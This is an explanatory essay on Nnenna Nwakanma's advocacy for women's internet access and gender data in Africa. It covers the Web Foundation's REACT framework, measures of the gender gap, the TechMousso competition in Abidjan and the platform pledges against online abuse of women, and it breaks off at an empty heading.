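# Nnenna Nwakanma on women, the digital gender gap and technology policy

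## Nwakanma's work and the campaign to get more women online

Nnenna Nwakanma is a Nigerian advocate of open technology and an independent digital policy consultant who has spent much of her career in Côte d'Ivoire. She argues for affordable internet access, open data (data that anyone is legally and technically able to use, change and share for any purpose) and a larger role for women in both. By 2009 she had her own consulting company, which advised governments, firms and development organisations on technology. By then she was also active in the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa and the Open Source Initiative, which promote software whose code anyone may read and reuse. She calls herself "Nnenna from the Internet", the name at the top of her short Internet Society biography, *Nnenna Nwakanma*.

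Nwakanma's longest public platform was the World Wide Web Foundation (the Web Foundation). She was its Africa regional coordinator in 2015, its interim policy director in 2019 and later its chief web advocate. UN Women introduced her by that last title in a feature on inequality during the Covid-19 pandemic. Her work at the foundation, all of it connected to the campaign to get more women online, included a competition and a 2018 report on public data about women, the campaign against online abuse, and speeches on behalf of civil society at international meetings.

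Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Rosemary Leith set up the Foundation in 2009 to campaign for an open web for everyone. Shaping Europe's *Closing the Digital Gender Gap* touches on this history in an interview with one of the Foundation's policy directors. The Foundation, which has since closed, worked on women's access through two networks. The Guardian Nigeria's *Economies lose $1tr to persistent digital gender gap* describes how one of them, the Alliance for Affordable Internet, brought companies, governments and civil society groups together to lower the cost of connecting. The other, Women's Rights Online, joined women's rights and digital rights groups in Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean for research and lobbying. Nwakanma spoke for this work and drew on it, but colleagues did most of the research.

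### Her argument in 2009, 2015 and 2019

In *Moving Things Forward*, an October 2009 interview, Nwakanma called technology the best thing that can happen to a woman. She reasoned that because women do many things at once, a good connection at home "will multiply the capacity of any woman who has the skills" to use it. She saw uses for it in running a business, taking part in government and recording African heritage in Africans' own words and pictures. But she put education first, for women and for their children. When the interviewer asked what worried her African clients about online learning, she listed electricity, then poorly paid teachers without computer training, then hardware and funding, but did not mention the price of a connection.

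On 16 April 2015, Nwakanma gave a keynote in The Hague at the Global Conference on Cyberspace, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society, and opened with the price of internet access. The text is in the Web Foundation's *All of the people, all of the Internet, all of the time* (2015). She cited the Alliance's finding that almost 60% of the world was offline in 2014, mainly because of high prices, and added that these prices hit the poor, women and rural people hardest. She also rejected zero-rating, which lets customers use a few chosen services without paying for the data, as unsustainable. Most of the speech was about surveillance and free expression, and she did not discuss barriers specific to women.

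By June 2019 she was putting it differently. When the interviewer for GalTalksTech's *Nnenna Nwakanma* (2019) asked how she was helping to attract more women to technology, she answered that women must first know that "our place in technology is a right, not 'help'". The question was about women who work in the field, so her answer was primarily a claim to jobs and influence. But she then turned to affordable access, content that responds to women's needs, and targets, which all matter to ordinary users too. She said that twenty years earlier she would have named coding as the skill women most needed, but she now put leadership first, then business and management, then communication, because "the major hurdles are not technological, they are human".

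This was probably not a change of mind, since the three audiences were very different and Nwakanma already described herself in 2009 as a human development activist who happened to use technology. The shift is more in who has to act. In the 2009 interview, a woman improves her own life with a connection and some skills. In 2019, Nwakanma also wanted targets and gender-responsive policy, meaning general policy designed to meet women's priorities as well as men's, because "a few women in a few places" was not enough.

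### REACT

Her 2019 answer followed the five letters of REACT, the Web Foundation's policy framework for closing the digital gender gap, which is the difference between men and women in internet access and in what they can do online. The Foundation presented REACT to governments on International Women's Day in *Closing the Digital Gender Gap* (2017). Sarpong and Azelmat (2021) attached concrete measures to each letter in *Understanding ICT Laws, Policy and Gender*, a set of training slides from the Alliance and the Association for Progressive Communications.

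R is for Rights. A government should protect women's rights online in law and make the law work, for instance by giving police and judges the training and resources to deal with online violence.

The goals under E, for Education, are to teach digital skills in primary and secondary schools and give women equal access to higher education. The concrete measure is to include basic digital literacy in the curriculum at every level. The World Bank reported that, outside schools, the Foundation worked with the Equals Partnership and German Development Cooperation to run a fund that paid for grassroots training of women and girls.

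A stands for Access, which means affordable or free access to an open web. The Alliance's target, "1 for 2", was for one gigabyte of mobile data to cost no more than 2% of average monthly income.

C stands for Content that is relevant to women and that they use. A government can start by auditing its own websites for what they offer women, in local languages as well as official ones.

T stands for Targets, meaning measurable goals for gender equality with a budget behind them. A national broadband plan, for example, might set a date by which as many women as men are to be online. Research by the two networks found that most countries had no such measurable, time-bound target, and many also lacked the data to check whether one had been met. Sarpong and Azelmat counted only 113 countries that sent the responsible United Nations agency separate data on women's and men's internet access.

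Many governments keep universal service and access funds, usually filled by a levy on telephone companies, to extend connections to people whom the market does not reach. The Foundation and the Alliance estimated that US$408 million in such funds lay unspent across Africa, according to *Why policymakers need to tackle the digital gender gap*, an OpenGlobalRights article from the Women's Rights Online network. The article called on governments to spend at least half of the funds' money on projects for women's access and use. It cited Ghana, where women were signing up for digital training that the national fund paid for. In Nigeria, the broadband plan encouraged civil society groups and private institutions to train women, but the training mostly reached women who were already online.

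### Two ways to measure the gap

Organizations measure the gap in two ways, which give different figures for the same data. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, subtract the percentage of women online from the percentage of men online and divide the difference by the men's percentage. The Foundation divides the same difference by the women's percentage.

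Suppose 50% of men and 40% of women use the internet. Women are then 20% less likely than men to be online (10 divided by 50), and men are 25% more likely than women to be online (10 divided by 40). The Foundation uses the second figure, which Sarpong and Azelmat defend because it shows a government how many more women have to come online. In the example, if the country has as many women as men, the number of women online must grow by 25% to match the number of men.

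A gap of *F* on the Foundation's measure equals a gap of *F* ÷ (1 + *F*) on the ITU's. The Foundation's best-known statistic of 2020, that men were 21% more likely than women to be online worldwide, therefore becomes 0.21 ÷ 1.21, or about 17%, on the ITU's measure. For the least developed countries, 52% becomes about 34%. The Foundation's figure is always higher, and the difference between the two figures grows as the gap widens.

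The formula does not explain every disagreement. The ITU also publishes a parity score, the women's percentage divided by the men's, so a score of 0.92 means the women's percentage is 8% lower than the men's. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) put the world score at 0.92 for both 2019 and 2025. The Foundation's 21%, which drew on the ITU's data of the time, implies a gap of 17% on the same measure, about twice as large. The ITU has probably revised its earlier figures since then, as it does when better data come in. By its current numbers, the 21% was too high even when the Foundation published it.

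### The 2020 survey and the quality of access

For the Web Foundation's *Women's Rights Online* (2020), researchers surveyed almost 10,000 women and men in Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia and Uganda, and held focus groups and interviews. Chair, Brudvig and Cameron led the report, and Nwakanma helped review the Igbo translation of its summary.

The gender gap in basic internet access was relatively narrow in three of the four countries, including Colombia, where it was 1%. In Uganda, however, men were 43% more likely than women to be online, a gap of about 30% on the ITU's measure.

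Basic access is a low standard, however. The usual United Nations definition counts anyone who has used the internet in the past three months, from any place and on any device, so a woman who borrowed her brother's phone once in that time counts the same as a man with fast broadband at home. The Alliance proposed a stricter standard, meaningful connectivity, with four conditions: a 4G mobile connection, a smartphone, an unlimited broadband connection in some regular place, and daily use. When the researchers applied it in Colombia, the measured gender gap rose from 1% to 17%. A country can therefore be close to parity in basic access while its women have slower connections, worse devices or less regular use.

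Men and women in the survey also differed in what they did online. Men were 29% more likely than women to comment on politics, the economy and social questions, and also 29% more likely to offer goods or services for sale. Women trusted companies less, with 54% unwilling to let companies use any of their data, compared with 47% of men.

A year later, the Alliance for Affordable Internet's *The Costs of Exclusion* (2021) estimated the economic cost of the gender gap in internet use in 32 low- and lower-middle-income countries, where just over a third of women were online, compared with almost half of men. Twenty of the countries were African, including Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Women exclusion in digital transformation costs economies $1tr in 10 years*. The report applied each country's gender gap to existing ITU models of how much economic output rises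 as more people get mobile and fixed broadband. According to the Web Foundation's summary, the estimated losses were $1 trillion in output over a decade, including $126 billion in 2020, and about $24 billion a year in taxes.

These are large numbers to use in lobbying a finance ministry, and they warrant some caution. Models of this kind estimate how a general rise in broadband use affects an economy. Applying them to women who are offline assumes that a woman who comes online adds about as much as the average new user did. She may add less, at least at first, if she has little schooling, no capital and no free time. The estimate is better evidence that the loss is large than that it is $126 billion.

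### Africa in 2025 and 2026

The global gap has begun to close. ITU (2026) estimated in November that 79% of men and 74% of women use the internet, a parity score of 0.94. Africa is far behind but has moved faster. Its score rose from 0.70 in 2019 to 0.78 in 2025, when 40% of men and 31% of women were online, according to ITU figures reported in The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. Year-to-year comparisons are risky because the ITU revises its estimates. Its figures for 2024 were 43% of men and 31% of women, according to ITWeb Africa's *African women have lower levels of digital skills*, and the apparent drop among men by 2025 is probably due to a revision.

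The GSMA counts only adults' use of mobile internet, and its figure for Sub-Saharan Africa excludes North Africa. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (GSMA, 2026) reports that the gender gap in Sub-Saharan Africa, measured relative to men's use, fell from 36% in 2017 to 26% in 2025, while the share of women using mobile internet rose from 23% to 35%. These figures imply that men's use rose from about 36% to about 47%, so the difference between men's and women's use shrank only from about 13 percentage points to about 12. Because the population grew, the number of women not using mobile internet rose from 211 million to 226 million. The gap is 34% in rural areas and 21% in urban areas, according to ITWeb's (2026) coverage of the same study.

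| Estimate | Gap as a share of men's use (ITU, GSMA) | Gap as a share of women's use (Web Foundation) |
|---|---|---|
| World, Web Foundation, 2020 | about 17% | 21% |
| Least developed countries, Web Foundation, 2020 | about 34% | 52% |
| Uganda, Web Foundation survey, 2020 | about 30% | 43% |
| World, ITU, 2026 | about 6% | about 7% |
| Africa, ITU, 2025 | about 22% | about 28% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, mobile internet, GSMA, 2025 | 26% | about 35% |

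### Whether cheaper access is enough

Coverage is no longer the main obstacle in Africa. Mobile broadband reaches 92% of the continent's people, but only 28% use it on a device of their own, according to GSMA figures in allAfrica (2026). Price is still an obstacle in the least developed countries, where a basic mobile data package costs a median of 6.1% of average income, three times the 2% that the ITU treats as affordable. A woman who earns less than the average pays a larger share of her income, which is one good reason to accept what Nwakanma said in The Hague.

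The effect depends on which price comes down, though. In GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), the top reported barriers to getting online are the cost of a handset and a lack of literacy and digital skills. The cost of data is more of a barrier for women who are already online and want to do more there. The Alliance's "1 for 2" target is about data, so meeting it would probably help connected women more than the 66% of women in Sub-Saharan Africa who have no smartphone. The GSMA also reports that women who own a smartphone use the internet much as men do. This is encouraging, but these women are likely to have more money and schooling than women without smartphones, and a subsidised phone would not provide the missing income or education.

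The Foundation's surveys suggest that a lack of skills keeps many women offline. In 2020, half of the rural women who stayed offline, and 45% of the urban ones, gave not knowing how to use the internet as a reason. This is hard to separate from price, because a woman who has never been able to afford a phone will also say she does not know how to use one. An earlier survey, in poor areas of ten cities, found a gap that is harder to explain by price. Women there were about 50% less likely than men to be online, although nearly everyone had a mobile phone and both sexes faced the same tariffs. Women's lower incomes must be part of the reason. Lack of time is another. Chenai Chair, who managed the Foundation's research on gender, told the Alliance for Affordable Internet that unpaid family and domestic work keeps many women offline. In 2009 Nwakanma had thought a home connection would help women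 so much because they had so many tasks. Custom also plays a part. The Foundation cited research by Intel in which a fifth of women in India and Egypt thought the internet was not appropriate for them.

Comparisons between countries also support this, though not conclusively. Small island states have reached gender parity in internet use although fewer than two thirds of their people are online, so low use does not by itself explain a wide gap. The Foundation's reviewers scored four West and Central African countries out of ten on several headings. Nigeria came first on affordability, with 5, but scored only 2 for access and women's empowerment and 2 for skills. The strongest evidence for subsidies comes from Costa Rica, which paid to connect poor households, most of them headed by women. Internet use in the country rose from 28% in 2007 to 66% in 2016, by which time slightly more women than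 men were online.

Costa Rica's money went largely to households headed by women. A general price cut goes to everyone, and where men have more income, more schooling and more say over the family phone, they are likely to take it up at least as fast as women. Cheaper access alone would then bring many more African women online but leave the gap in percentage points roughly unchanged, which is close to what happened in Sub-Saharan Africa between 2017 and 2025. The demand that half of the universal service funds go to women's access and use fits this evidence better than "1 for 2" does, provided part of the money pays for handsets and training.

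## TechMousso and the search for public data about women

A government can promise half of a universal service fund to women, but nobody can check whether it kept the promise without separate data on women and men, which statisticians call sex-disaggregated data. Two of Nwakanma's projects at the Web Foundation dealt with the shortage of such data in Africa: a 2016 competition in Côte d'Ivoire and a 2018 report on the continent.

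In a comment for the Web Foundation's *Mafubo win the first gender data competition in Abidjan* (2016), Nwakanma explained that to correct inequalities, "we must know what is happening when and where and to whom", and data is how people find out.

This is partly an argument for counting women separately. If 60% of the adults in a district can read, the rate may be the same for women and men, or it may be 80% for men and 40% for women. These cases call for quite different literacy programmes. The argument also supports open data, because a ministry can count women carefully but keep the results to itself, and women's groups need the figures to hold it to its promises. Neither separate counts nor open data corrects inequality on its own. Nwakanma claimed that equality requires this knowledge, which is easier to defend than a claim that publishing data produces equality.

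### The competition in Abidjan

TechMousso takes its name from "mousso", the Bambara word for woman. The Foundation ran it in Côte d'Ivoire with Data2X, a United Nations Foundation initiative on data about women and girls, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a United States government aid agency. Nwakanma was a leading member of the local team.

The project began with a workshop for officials and civil society groups. Vaughn's account for the MCC, *Seven Lessons Learned from Launching Our First Gender Data Competition* (2017), puts attendance at more than 60, while the Web Foundation reported over 70. At the project's data forum in April 2016, civil society groups asked for data on women's economic opportunities, political participation, health and gender-based violence, and on public budgets and spending. According to Brandusescu and Nwakanma's *Is open data working for women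 in Africa?* (2018), the national statistics institute had mostly population figures, and its staff admitted they might not be able to update them.

About 80 teams then entered proposals under five themes, including health, education, legal rights and women's economic empowerment. The organisers chose 40 for the semi-finals and 20 for the final. Finalists had until early July to develop their ideas, with training from partners such as the African Development Bank, the telephone company Orange and the statistics institute. Each team had to include at least one woman, and women led two of the three winning teams.

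Mafubo won the first prize of $10,000 for a web application to connect maternity wards, so that staff could see where beds and equipment were free and keep track of pregnant women. Maurice Communications came second with jewellery carrying a code that a doctor can scan in an emergency to read the wearer's medical history. Larit-LabTIC came third for building a platform that collects anonymous reports of gender-based violence and maps them for the authorities. Ten teams shared prizes totalling $25,000.

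The Foundation had wanted the contest to promote the use of open government data, but none of the three winning projects, as their makers described them, depended on it. Each gathered new information from women. That was a sensible response to a statistics office with little to offer. Mafubo's president, Apata (2016), complained in *The case for gender data from Côte d'Ivoire* that the data needed to tackle maternal deaths was often out of date. But because the winners collected their own data, TechMousso is better evidence of the demand for data about women than of the value of open data. The Foundation also ran the Open Data Barometer, an international survey of how governments publish and use data. Under the rules in *ODB 4th Edition Research Handbook* (Iglesias, Robinson and colleagues, 2017), its researchers could count an application that collects reports from the public as an impact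 of open data only if it used government data.

### The funder's lessons and the fate of the projects

Vaughn called TechMousso a success and gave much of the credit to a "stellar" Ivorian team, naming Nwakanma. But she thought four months had been too short and advised future organisers to allow at least six, half of them for planning. Costs exceeded the original estimates, partly because organisers tend to forget items such as marketing and internet access for the teams. She put a realistic budget for a contest of this size at $250,000, ten times the prize money. Working in several languages and across several organisations had also slowed approvals.

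Vaughn's last lesson, and the most important for judging the results, was that future organisers should find a government or company partner to take the projects further. Apart from awarding the prizes, TechMousso's organisers could do little for the winners after the contest. The ten teams shared $25,000, an average of $2,500 each, enough to pay a software developer for only a short time.

Six months after the final, *Gender Data Solutions Go Local* (Johnson, 2017), a report for Data2X, described the progress of six of the projects. Mafubo's team was looking for funding and talking to the ministry for women. The violence map, Dblamou, was already running. Kalanda, which answers women's questions about sexual and reproductive health by text message, had 13,300 registered participants. Agro.Gender, a tool for data on women and men in farming, had won a prize at the 2016 United Nations climate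 conference in Marrakech.

The jewellery project was still running in September 2024 as a digital health company called Pass Santé Mousso, led by its founder, Corine Maurice Ouattara, according to *Corine Maurice Ouattara Optimizes Patient Care With Technology* (Koba, 2024). The company had added a bracelet, a card and a mobile application, and had won further awards, though Koba gave no number of users. Ouattara was motivated by her own experience of being given the wrong treatment by a doctor who did not know her medical history. Mafubo had planned to test its software in maternity hospitals in Abidjan and four other towns. It is unclear whether those trials took place, or how long Dblamou stayed in use. One surviving company is a respectable result for a first contest, but it is not yet evidence that many women's health or safety improved.

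### The 2018 report

For the 2018 report Nwakanma worked with Ana Brandusescu, who had also helped write the Barometer's research handbook. They drew on research by partner organisations in Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, and on a questionnaire that was online for one month in French and English. Experts in 12 countries answered it, including the four with partners. For figures on a larger scale they turned to the Barometer. In 28 African countries it showed the following for data that separates women from men:

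| Subject | Countries with sex-disaggregated data online, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Education | 23 (82%) |
| National statistics | 21 (75%) |
| Health | 19 (68%) |
| Crime | 10 (36%) |

Africa was close to the world average on these counts. Even on crime, where it did worst, the worldwide share was only 32%.

Brandusescu and Nwakanma also reported that 373 of 375 datasets in sub-Saharan Africa were closed. The Barometer's researchers examined 15 kinds of data, including budgets, land ownership and health, in each of 25 countries in the region. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *Open Data Movement Reaches Turning Point*, a dataset counted as open only if it was online, free of charge, machine readable, available to download in bulk and under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The finding is compatible with the table because data can be online without being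 open. For example, a scanned page of school enrolment figures for girls and boys on a ministry's website is sex-disaggregated data online, but it is not open data because it is not machine readable.

Nigeria, for example, had sex-disaggregated data online for all four subjects in the table. But the Open Data Barometer's *Sub Saharan Africa* explains that the country's health and education datasets were no longer fully open because they lacked open licences. Only Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo had a fully open dataset, one each.

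The other 373 include data that anyone can read on a website as well as data that no government has published, so calling them all "closed" is too strong. A campaigner can take one number for a leaflet from a scanned page, but scanned pages are of little use to a programmer who wants to compare every district over ten years. Without a licence, she also may not be allowed to republish what she finds. Licensing was a problem well beyond Africa, as only a quarter of all the datasets in the Open Data Barometer's *Global Report* had an open licence.

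The table has the opposite weakness of making the supply look better than it was. A country can publish health data by sex without covering the subjects that women's groups ask about. Kenya had run a national data portal for several years, but Brandusescu and Nwakanma found that it lacked key data on reproductive health, antenatal care, violence against women, land ownership and child custody. Data2X and the research group Open Data Watch later checked individual indicators instead of whole subjects, and found that almost half of the key gender indicators in sub-Saharan Africa were missing or did not separate women from men (Cornish, *Gender data gaps*, 2019). Their result is probably a better guide than the table to what a women's group would have found. The Barometer figures were also two years old when the 2018 report came out, since they covered the year to June 2016, according to the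 Open Data Barometer's *Methodology* (2017).

### "Policy failure"

Brandusescu and Nwakanma concluded that women's exclusion from the digital and data revolutions is "primarily due to policy failure", and that governments can reverse it. They found that many countries had no effective law giving people a right to public information. Where one existed, officials could still deter people by charging fees or asking who they were and why they wanted the data. Open data policies often remained drafts, as in Uganda and Tanzania, and did not mention women. Some governments were also retreating from transparency. Tanzania hosted the first Africa Open Data Conference in 2015, but two years later it suspended its work with the Open Government Partnership, calling the international transparency agreement a foreign intervention.

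Most of their recommendations follow from this. They recommend that governments pass laws on access to information, tie their open data policies to their national gender policies, and publish detailed, timely, sex-disaggregated data that computers can read. Governments should also use newspapers and radio to reach people who are offline, and spend public money on women's internet access, in line with REACT. Development agencies should pay specifically for collecting sex-disaggregated data.

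The diagnosis is worded more confidently than the evidence supports. Of the 12 countries in the questionnaire, four (33%) had both gender equality and access to information in their constitutions, and six (50%) had no legislation on them. The respondents were professionals in data or gender, who know the laws and the obstacles well but cannot speak for a market trader who has never looked for a dataset.

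Another problem is that the report's main example of using data effectively to empower women is TechMousso, which one of the report's two authors had helped to run. Brandusescu and Nwakanma wrote that the contest had created momentum, and that the Ivorian government was working to publish data on the same subjects and consulting civil society about it. Their involvement does not make this account wrong, but they did not mention the short timetable or the lack of support for winners, both of which Vaughn had described the year before. Vaughn's agency also had a stake in the project, which makes her criticisms more credible.

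Lack of money is the strongest rival explanation to policy failure, and some of the evidence for it is in the report itself. The Nigerian state of Kano was willing to open its data but could not pay for the work, and most large statistical offices lacked the capacity to run regular surveys. Six years later, Polity's *Meagre gender data blocks equality for African women* (2024) attributed slow progress to missing laws and policies, but also to stagnant funding and donors who tied their money to narrow projects. A budget is also a policy, but counting underfunding as "policy failure" makes the term cover almost everything and hides a practical difference. A government can publish the data it already has fairly cheaply, but an open data policy doesn't help if the survey was never carried out.

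The report also did not show that women use published data or benefit from it. Iglesias and colleagues told the Barometer's researchers to distinguish use from impact. An application that draws on open data shows use, but a claim of impact must link the application to a result, such as money saved. According to GIJN, researchers for the Barometer's fourth edition found "little or no evidence" that open data was contributing to social inclusion.

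Women may well benefit without ever opening a dataset, if others use it on their behalf. Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* describes students at Makerere University in Uganda who read survey data on gender-based violence and built a mobile application to direct survivors to services. Senegal's ministry for women is using the country's first survey of violence against women, from 2024, for its national plan. This route is more plausible than the one in the report's title, particularly as a gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of 18% of monthly income across Africa when Brandusescu and Nwakanma were writing. Training journalists, officials and women's groups to use data may therefore do as much good as a better portal.

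### Data on abuse and health

A planner needs to know when and where violence happens, and to whom, before opening a refuge for abused women. A violent husband could use the same details to work out that his wife has reported him.

One TechMousso finalist shows how easily this can happen. Cerco proposed a platform where victims of domestic violence could tell their stories without giving a name and get help from a volunteer psychologist. The platform would record the location of each report in the background to show where awareness campaigns were most needed, according to the Web Foundation's *TechMousso* (2016). In a village, a precise location can identify a single house. Dblamou showed its statistics by region or city, which is much safer, provided that the detailed reports behind the map stay secure and the totals are large enough that neighbours can't guess who is in them.

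Health projects carry a similar risk. Mafubo's software recorded a woman's name, age, marital status, residence, schooling, number of children and medical history. Apata wanted it to link hospitals and send women messages about appointments and the risks of pregnancy. A shared record could save a life when a woman in labour arrives at an unfamiliar hospital, but it would also let more people see her medical history. A message can also reveal a pregnancy to anyone who shares her phone.

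None of these individual records should ever be open data, because a government cannot control who uses data once it is published. Brandusescu and Nwakanma did not suggest publishing them. They warned that few African countries had strong privacy rules, even where the constitution protected privacy, as in Nigeria, and they called for data protection laws. However, their closing list of what an open data policy should contain includes comprehensive data that gives a "granular view", but not the removal of personal details. More detailed data on abuse can make the people in it easier to identify, so a policy has to state how small a group is too small to publish.

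Some of the laws they wanted now exist. Nigeria's data protection commission is enforcing privacy rules, and The Gambia passed a data protection law in November 2025, according to Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026). Egypt has adopted an open data policy, but its laws still allow indefinite surveillance, so more open government data does not guarantee more privacy for citizens. Even a well-enforced law often helps a woman only after her information has leaked. Competition organisers can act earlier, for instance by requiring entrants to store the district of a report instead of its coordinates.

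### Gender data in 2025 and 2026

Much more data about women has become available since 2018. In West and Central Africa, the share of the United Nations' gender-specific Sustainable Development Goal indicators with available data rose from 32% in 2019 to 43% in 2022 and 62.4% in 2025, according to UN Women's *Overview* of its statistics programme there. Its *Overview* for East and Southern Africa gives almost the same figures, at 30%, 41% and 62%. UN Women is reporting on its own programme, and part of the rise comes from new analysis of old surveys. But some of the data is new, including time-use surveys that Nigeria carried out in 2024 and Zimbabwe completed in 2025. Such surveys measure the unpaid work that Brandusescu and Nwakanma said no official economic indicator tracked.

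Other measures are less favourable. In 15 African countries, only 52% of gender-related indicators clearly separate data on women from data on men, an African Development Bank manager said in UNECA's *Africa unites to advance the rights and empowerment of women and girls* (2025), a report from a forum in Abidjan. UN Women and PARIS21, a partnership for better statistics, score countries on their capacity to produce and use gender data. The African average is 0.516 out of 1, with Kenya first at 0.756, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gender data is raising visibility for African women in the margins* (2025). UN Women finished a full assessment of Côte d'Ivoire's gender statistics in 2025, nine years after TechMousso exposed the gaps.

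Official statistics have also become more open. The African Development Bank (2025) reported that ten African countries scored above 60 out of 100 in the latest Open Data Inventory, up from two in 2020, and that Morocco, Burkina Faso and Senegal passed 75. The inventory uses a different test from the Barometer's, so these scores do not indicate how many of the 373 datasets are open today.

The greatest threat is to the surveys themselves. For four decades the United States paid for much of the Demographic and Health Surveys programme, which interviews households about births, deaths, health and violence. It stopped in February 2025, ending a contract worth $236.8 million (Jerving, 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). The decision disrupted the latest survey in 18 countries, 14 of them African, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Africa. For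 the least developed countries, the surveys had supplied 57% of the data behind the United Nations' estimates of child mortality and 48% of the data on adult mortality, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

The Gates Foundation stepped in with a $39 million grant that ends in 2028. By May 2026 the programme had 15 surveys under way, but its scope was narrower and some countries were still looking for money. At the Population Association of America's annual meeting that month, Funmilola OlaOlorun, a researcher at the University of Ibadan, said that Nigeria and other countries can no longer count on donors to pay for the surveys and that their governments will have to invest in them, PRB reported. TechMousso's partner Data2X (2026) announced in February that it is moving its programmes into Open Data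 Watch.

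## The campaign against the abuse of women online

Brandusescu and Nwakanma wanted governments, companies and women's groups to plan the use of public data together. In their 2018 findings, they wrote that women could take a real part in this work only if they had platforms where they could safely voice an opinion, and that online platforms were not safe.

By then the Web Foundation had been studying online gender-based violence for several years. The term covers digital abuse that targets people because of their gender, such as threats, stalking and the sharing of intimate images. The Tony Blair Institute's *Ten point strategy towards ending technology facilitated gender based violence africa* reports that the Foundation surveyed 86 countries in 2015 and judged that the legal systems of 74% of them did not respond properly to such abuse.

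The condition is too strong if taken literally, because many women speak out on platforms that are far from safe. One is Aisha, a leader of the Nigerian campaign to rescue the 276 schoolgirls whom a terrorist group kidnapped in 2014. In the Web Foundation's *Online Gender-Based Violence Story* (2022), she described living with the constant threat of attack.

The claim is easier to defend if it is about what online abuse keeps women from doing. According to survey figures in the Web Foundation's *Progress by social media platforms* (2022), 63% of women journalists had faced threats or harassment online, and roughly 40% of those, or about a quarter of all the women surveyed, avoided certain stories as a result. The National Democratic Institute, which trains women who run for office, found the same problem in politics. Its speaker at *Enabling a Safe Internet for Women and Girls* (2022), a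 session of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, called online abuse the biggest deterrent to women in public life.

### Nwakanma on safety

Nwakanma was the Foundation's chief web advocate around the time of its campaign against abuse, but its spokesperson on the subject was Azmina Dhrodia, senior policy manager for gender and data rights. Nwakanma spoke about safety more broadly. In So This Is My Why's *Creating a Free & Open Internet for All*, an interview during the Covid-19 pandemic, she described a web that is safe for everyone and asked every user to behave responsibly on it.

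She had received threats herself, some of them physical, and some countries had blacklisted her for what she said. She suggested that the people who threatened her felt their interests were in danger or disagreed with her, and she did not link the threats to her being a woman. She kept talking to them, and some later became her friends.

That can work with an official or a colleague whom she will meet again, but it is much harder with a crowd of strangers. Kgomotso Modise, a South African court reporter, described an attack by such a crowd in Global Voices' *Sixteen days of activism amid the rise of digital harm across Africa*. After she criticised extrajudicial killings, trolls took childhood photographs from her Facebook account and posted them with threats of sexual violence against her and her underage niece.

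Anonymous accounts make such attacks easier, but Nwakanma's early experience online suggests why banning them would be a poor remedy. She started an online football team and liked that nobody would know she was a girl. Similarly, young women whom the Web Foundation consulted put emojis in their names to make their accounts harder for abusers to find.

### The 2021 workshops

In a 2020 letter, Berners-Lee warned that the web was not safe enough for many people. The Foundation and the World Association of Girl Guides and Girl Scouts had surveyed young women, and over half had experienced violence online, according to DW Akademie's *Berners-Lee*. Between March 2020 and February 2021, the Foundation brought technology companies, civil society groups, officials and academics together for four consultations. The design firms Feminist Internet and Craig Walker then led three workshops in April 2021,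 according to the Web Foundation's project site.

The workshops used five personas, or invented profiles, of highly visible women such as politicians, journalists and activists. According to the Web Foundation's *Project update* (2021), small groups of participants each designed a prototype for a specific problem that one of these women might face. The prototypes informed recommendations on how women report abuse and on what the Foundation called curation, meaning what women see and who can respond to them.

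A persona makes designers ask what one particular woman needs, which is probably more useful than asking what users in general want. But a highly visible woman typically faces many hostile strangers, and other women face different problems. *Online abuse is real violence* (2025), an Africa Renewal article by two regional directors of the United Nations Population Fund, describes a young woman in Kenya whose naked photographs and videos were posted in her village's Facebook group, where limiting who could reply to her own posts would not have helped her.

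### The pledges and the 2022 review

Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter announced their pledges on 1 July 2021 at the Generation Equality Forum, a United Nations meeting in Paris. They made eight promises on curation and reporting. They also agreed to test the workshop prototypes, keep to a clear timetable and publish data on their progress, according to the Web Foundation's *Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter make unprecedented commitments to tackle the abuse* (2021). The Foundation promised to report on them every year. Dhrodia called the pledges a major win and hoped they would lead the companies to make tackling abuse a top priority.

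The first review, the Web Foundation's *Strengthening Accountability for Online Gender-Based Violence*, came out in September 2022. The Foundation worked on it with two other organisations, Glitch and Social Finance, and consulted more than 70 people in over 30 countries, but the review relied mostly on the companies' own announcements to assess their progress. Its headings were broader than the eight promises, so the match in this table is approximate.

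| Promise of July 2021 | Changes in the September 2022 review |
|---|---|
| Finer settings for who can see, share, comment on or reply to posts | Two of four companies: Twitter, and Meta (Facebook's new name) on Instagram |
| Simpler language | None listed |
| Easier access to safety tools | Two of four, Twitter and TikTok, testing reminders about the tools |
| Less abuse reaching women in the first place | Two of four with better filters, though the only examples are from Instagram |
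| A way to track and manage reports | None on the platforms themselves; a separate tool, Harassment Manager, from Google and Twitter |
| More capacity to judge context and language | None confirmed |
| More guidance during reporting | New reporting process at Twitter; clearer guidance at TikTok |
| More help and support during reporting | None listed |

The reviewers thought Twitter had made the most progress. Its optional Safety Mode blocked accounts for seven days if they sent insults or repeated uninvited replies, and Twitter Circle let a user show a post to no more than 150 chosen people. Meta's changes were mostly on Instagram, including Limits, which hid comments and message requests from people who did not follow the user or had only recently started to. Meta had done little to improve reporting beyond making the option more prominent on Messenger. TikTok had announced no change to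 its reporting process, and the reviewers found no new steps on YouTube, which Google owns.

It is also unclear how much of this the pledges caused. Harassment Manager helps journalists and public figures find and record abusive posts, and mute or block the senders. Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed it with Twitter, presented the tool as delivering on its commitment to tackle violence against women online, but also as the result of several years of research, so work on it must have begun before the workshops. The pledges may have sped up the work, or just given the company an occasion to announce it.

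The reviewers could say even less about results. Twitter reported that its new process had produced 50% more reports it could act on during testing, which is encouraging but is the company's own figure. The best evidence was for a measure outside the eight promises, Twitter's prompt asking users to reconsider a harmful post before they sent it. A peer-reviewed study of 200,000 tweets found that the prompt had a small effect, leading to 6% fewer offensive tweets.

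### Measuring the abuse

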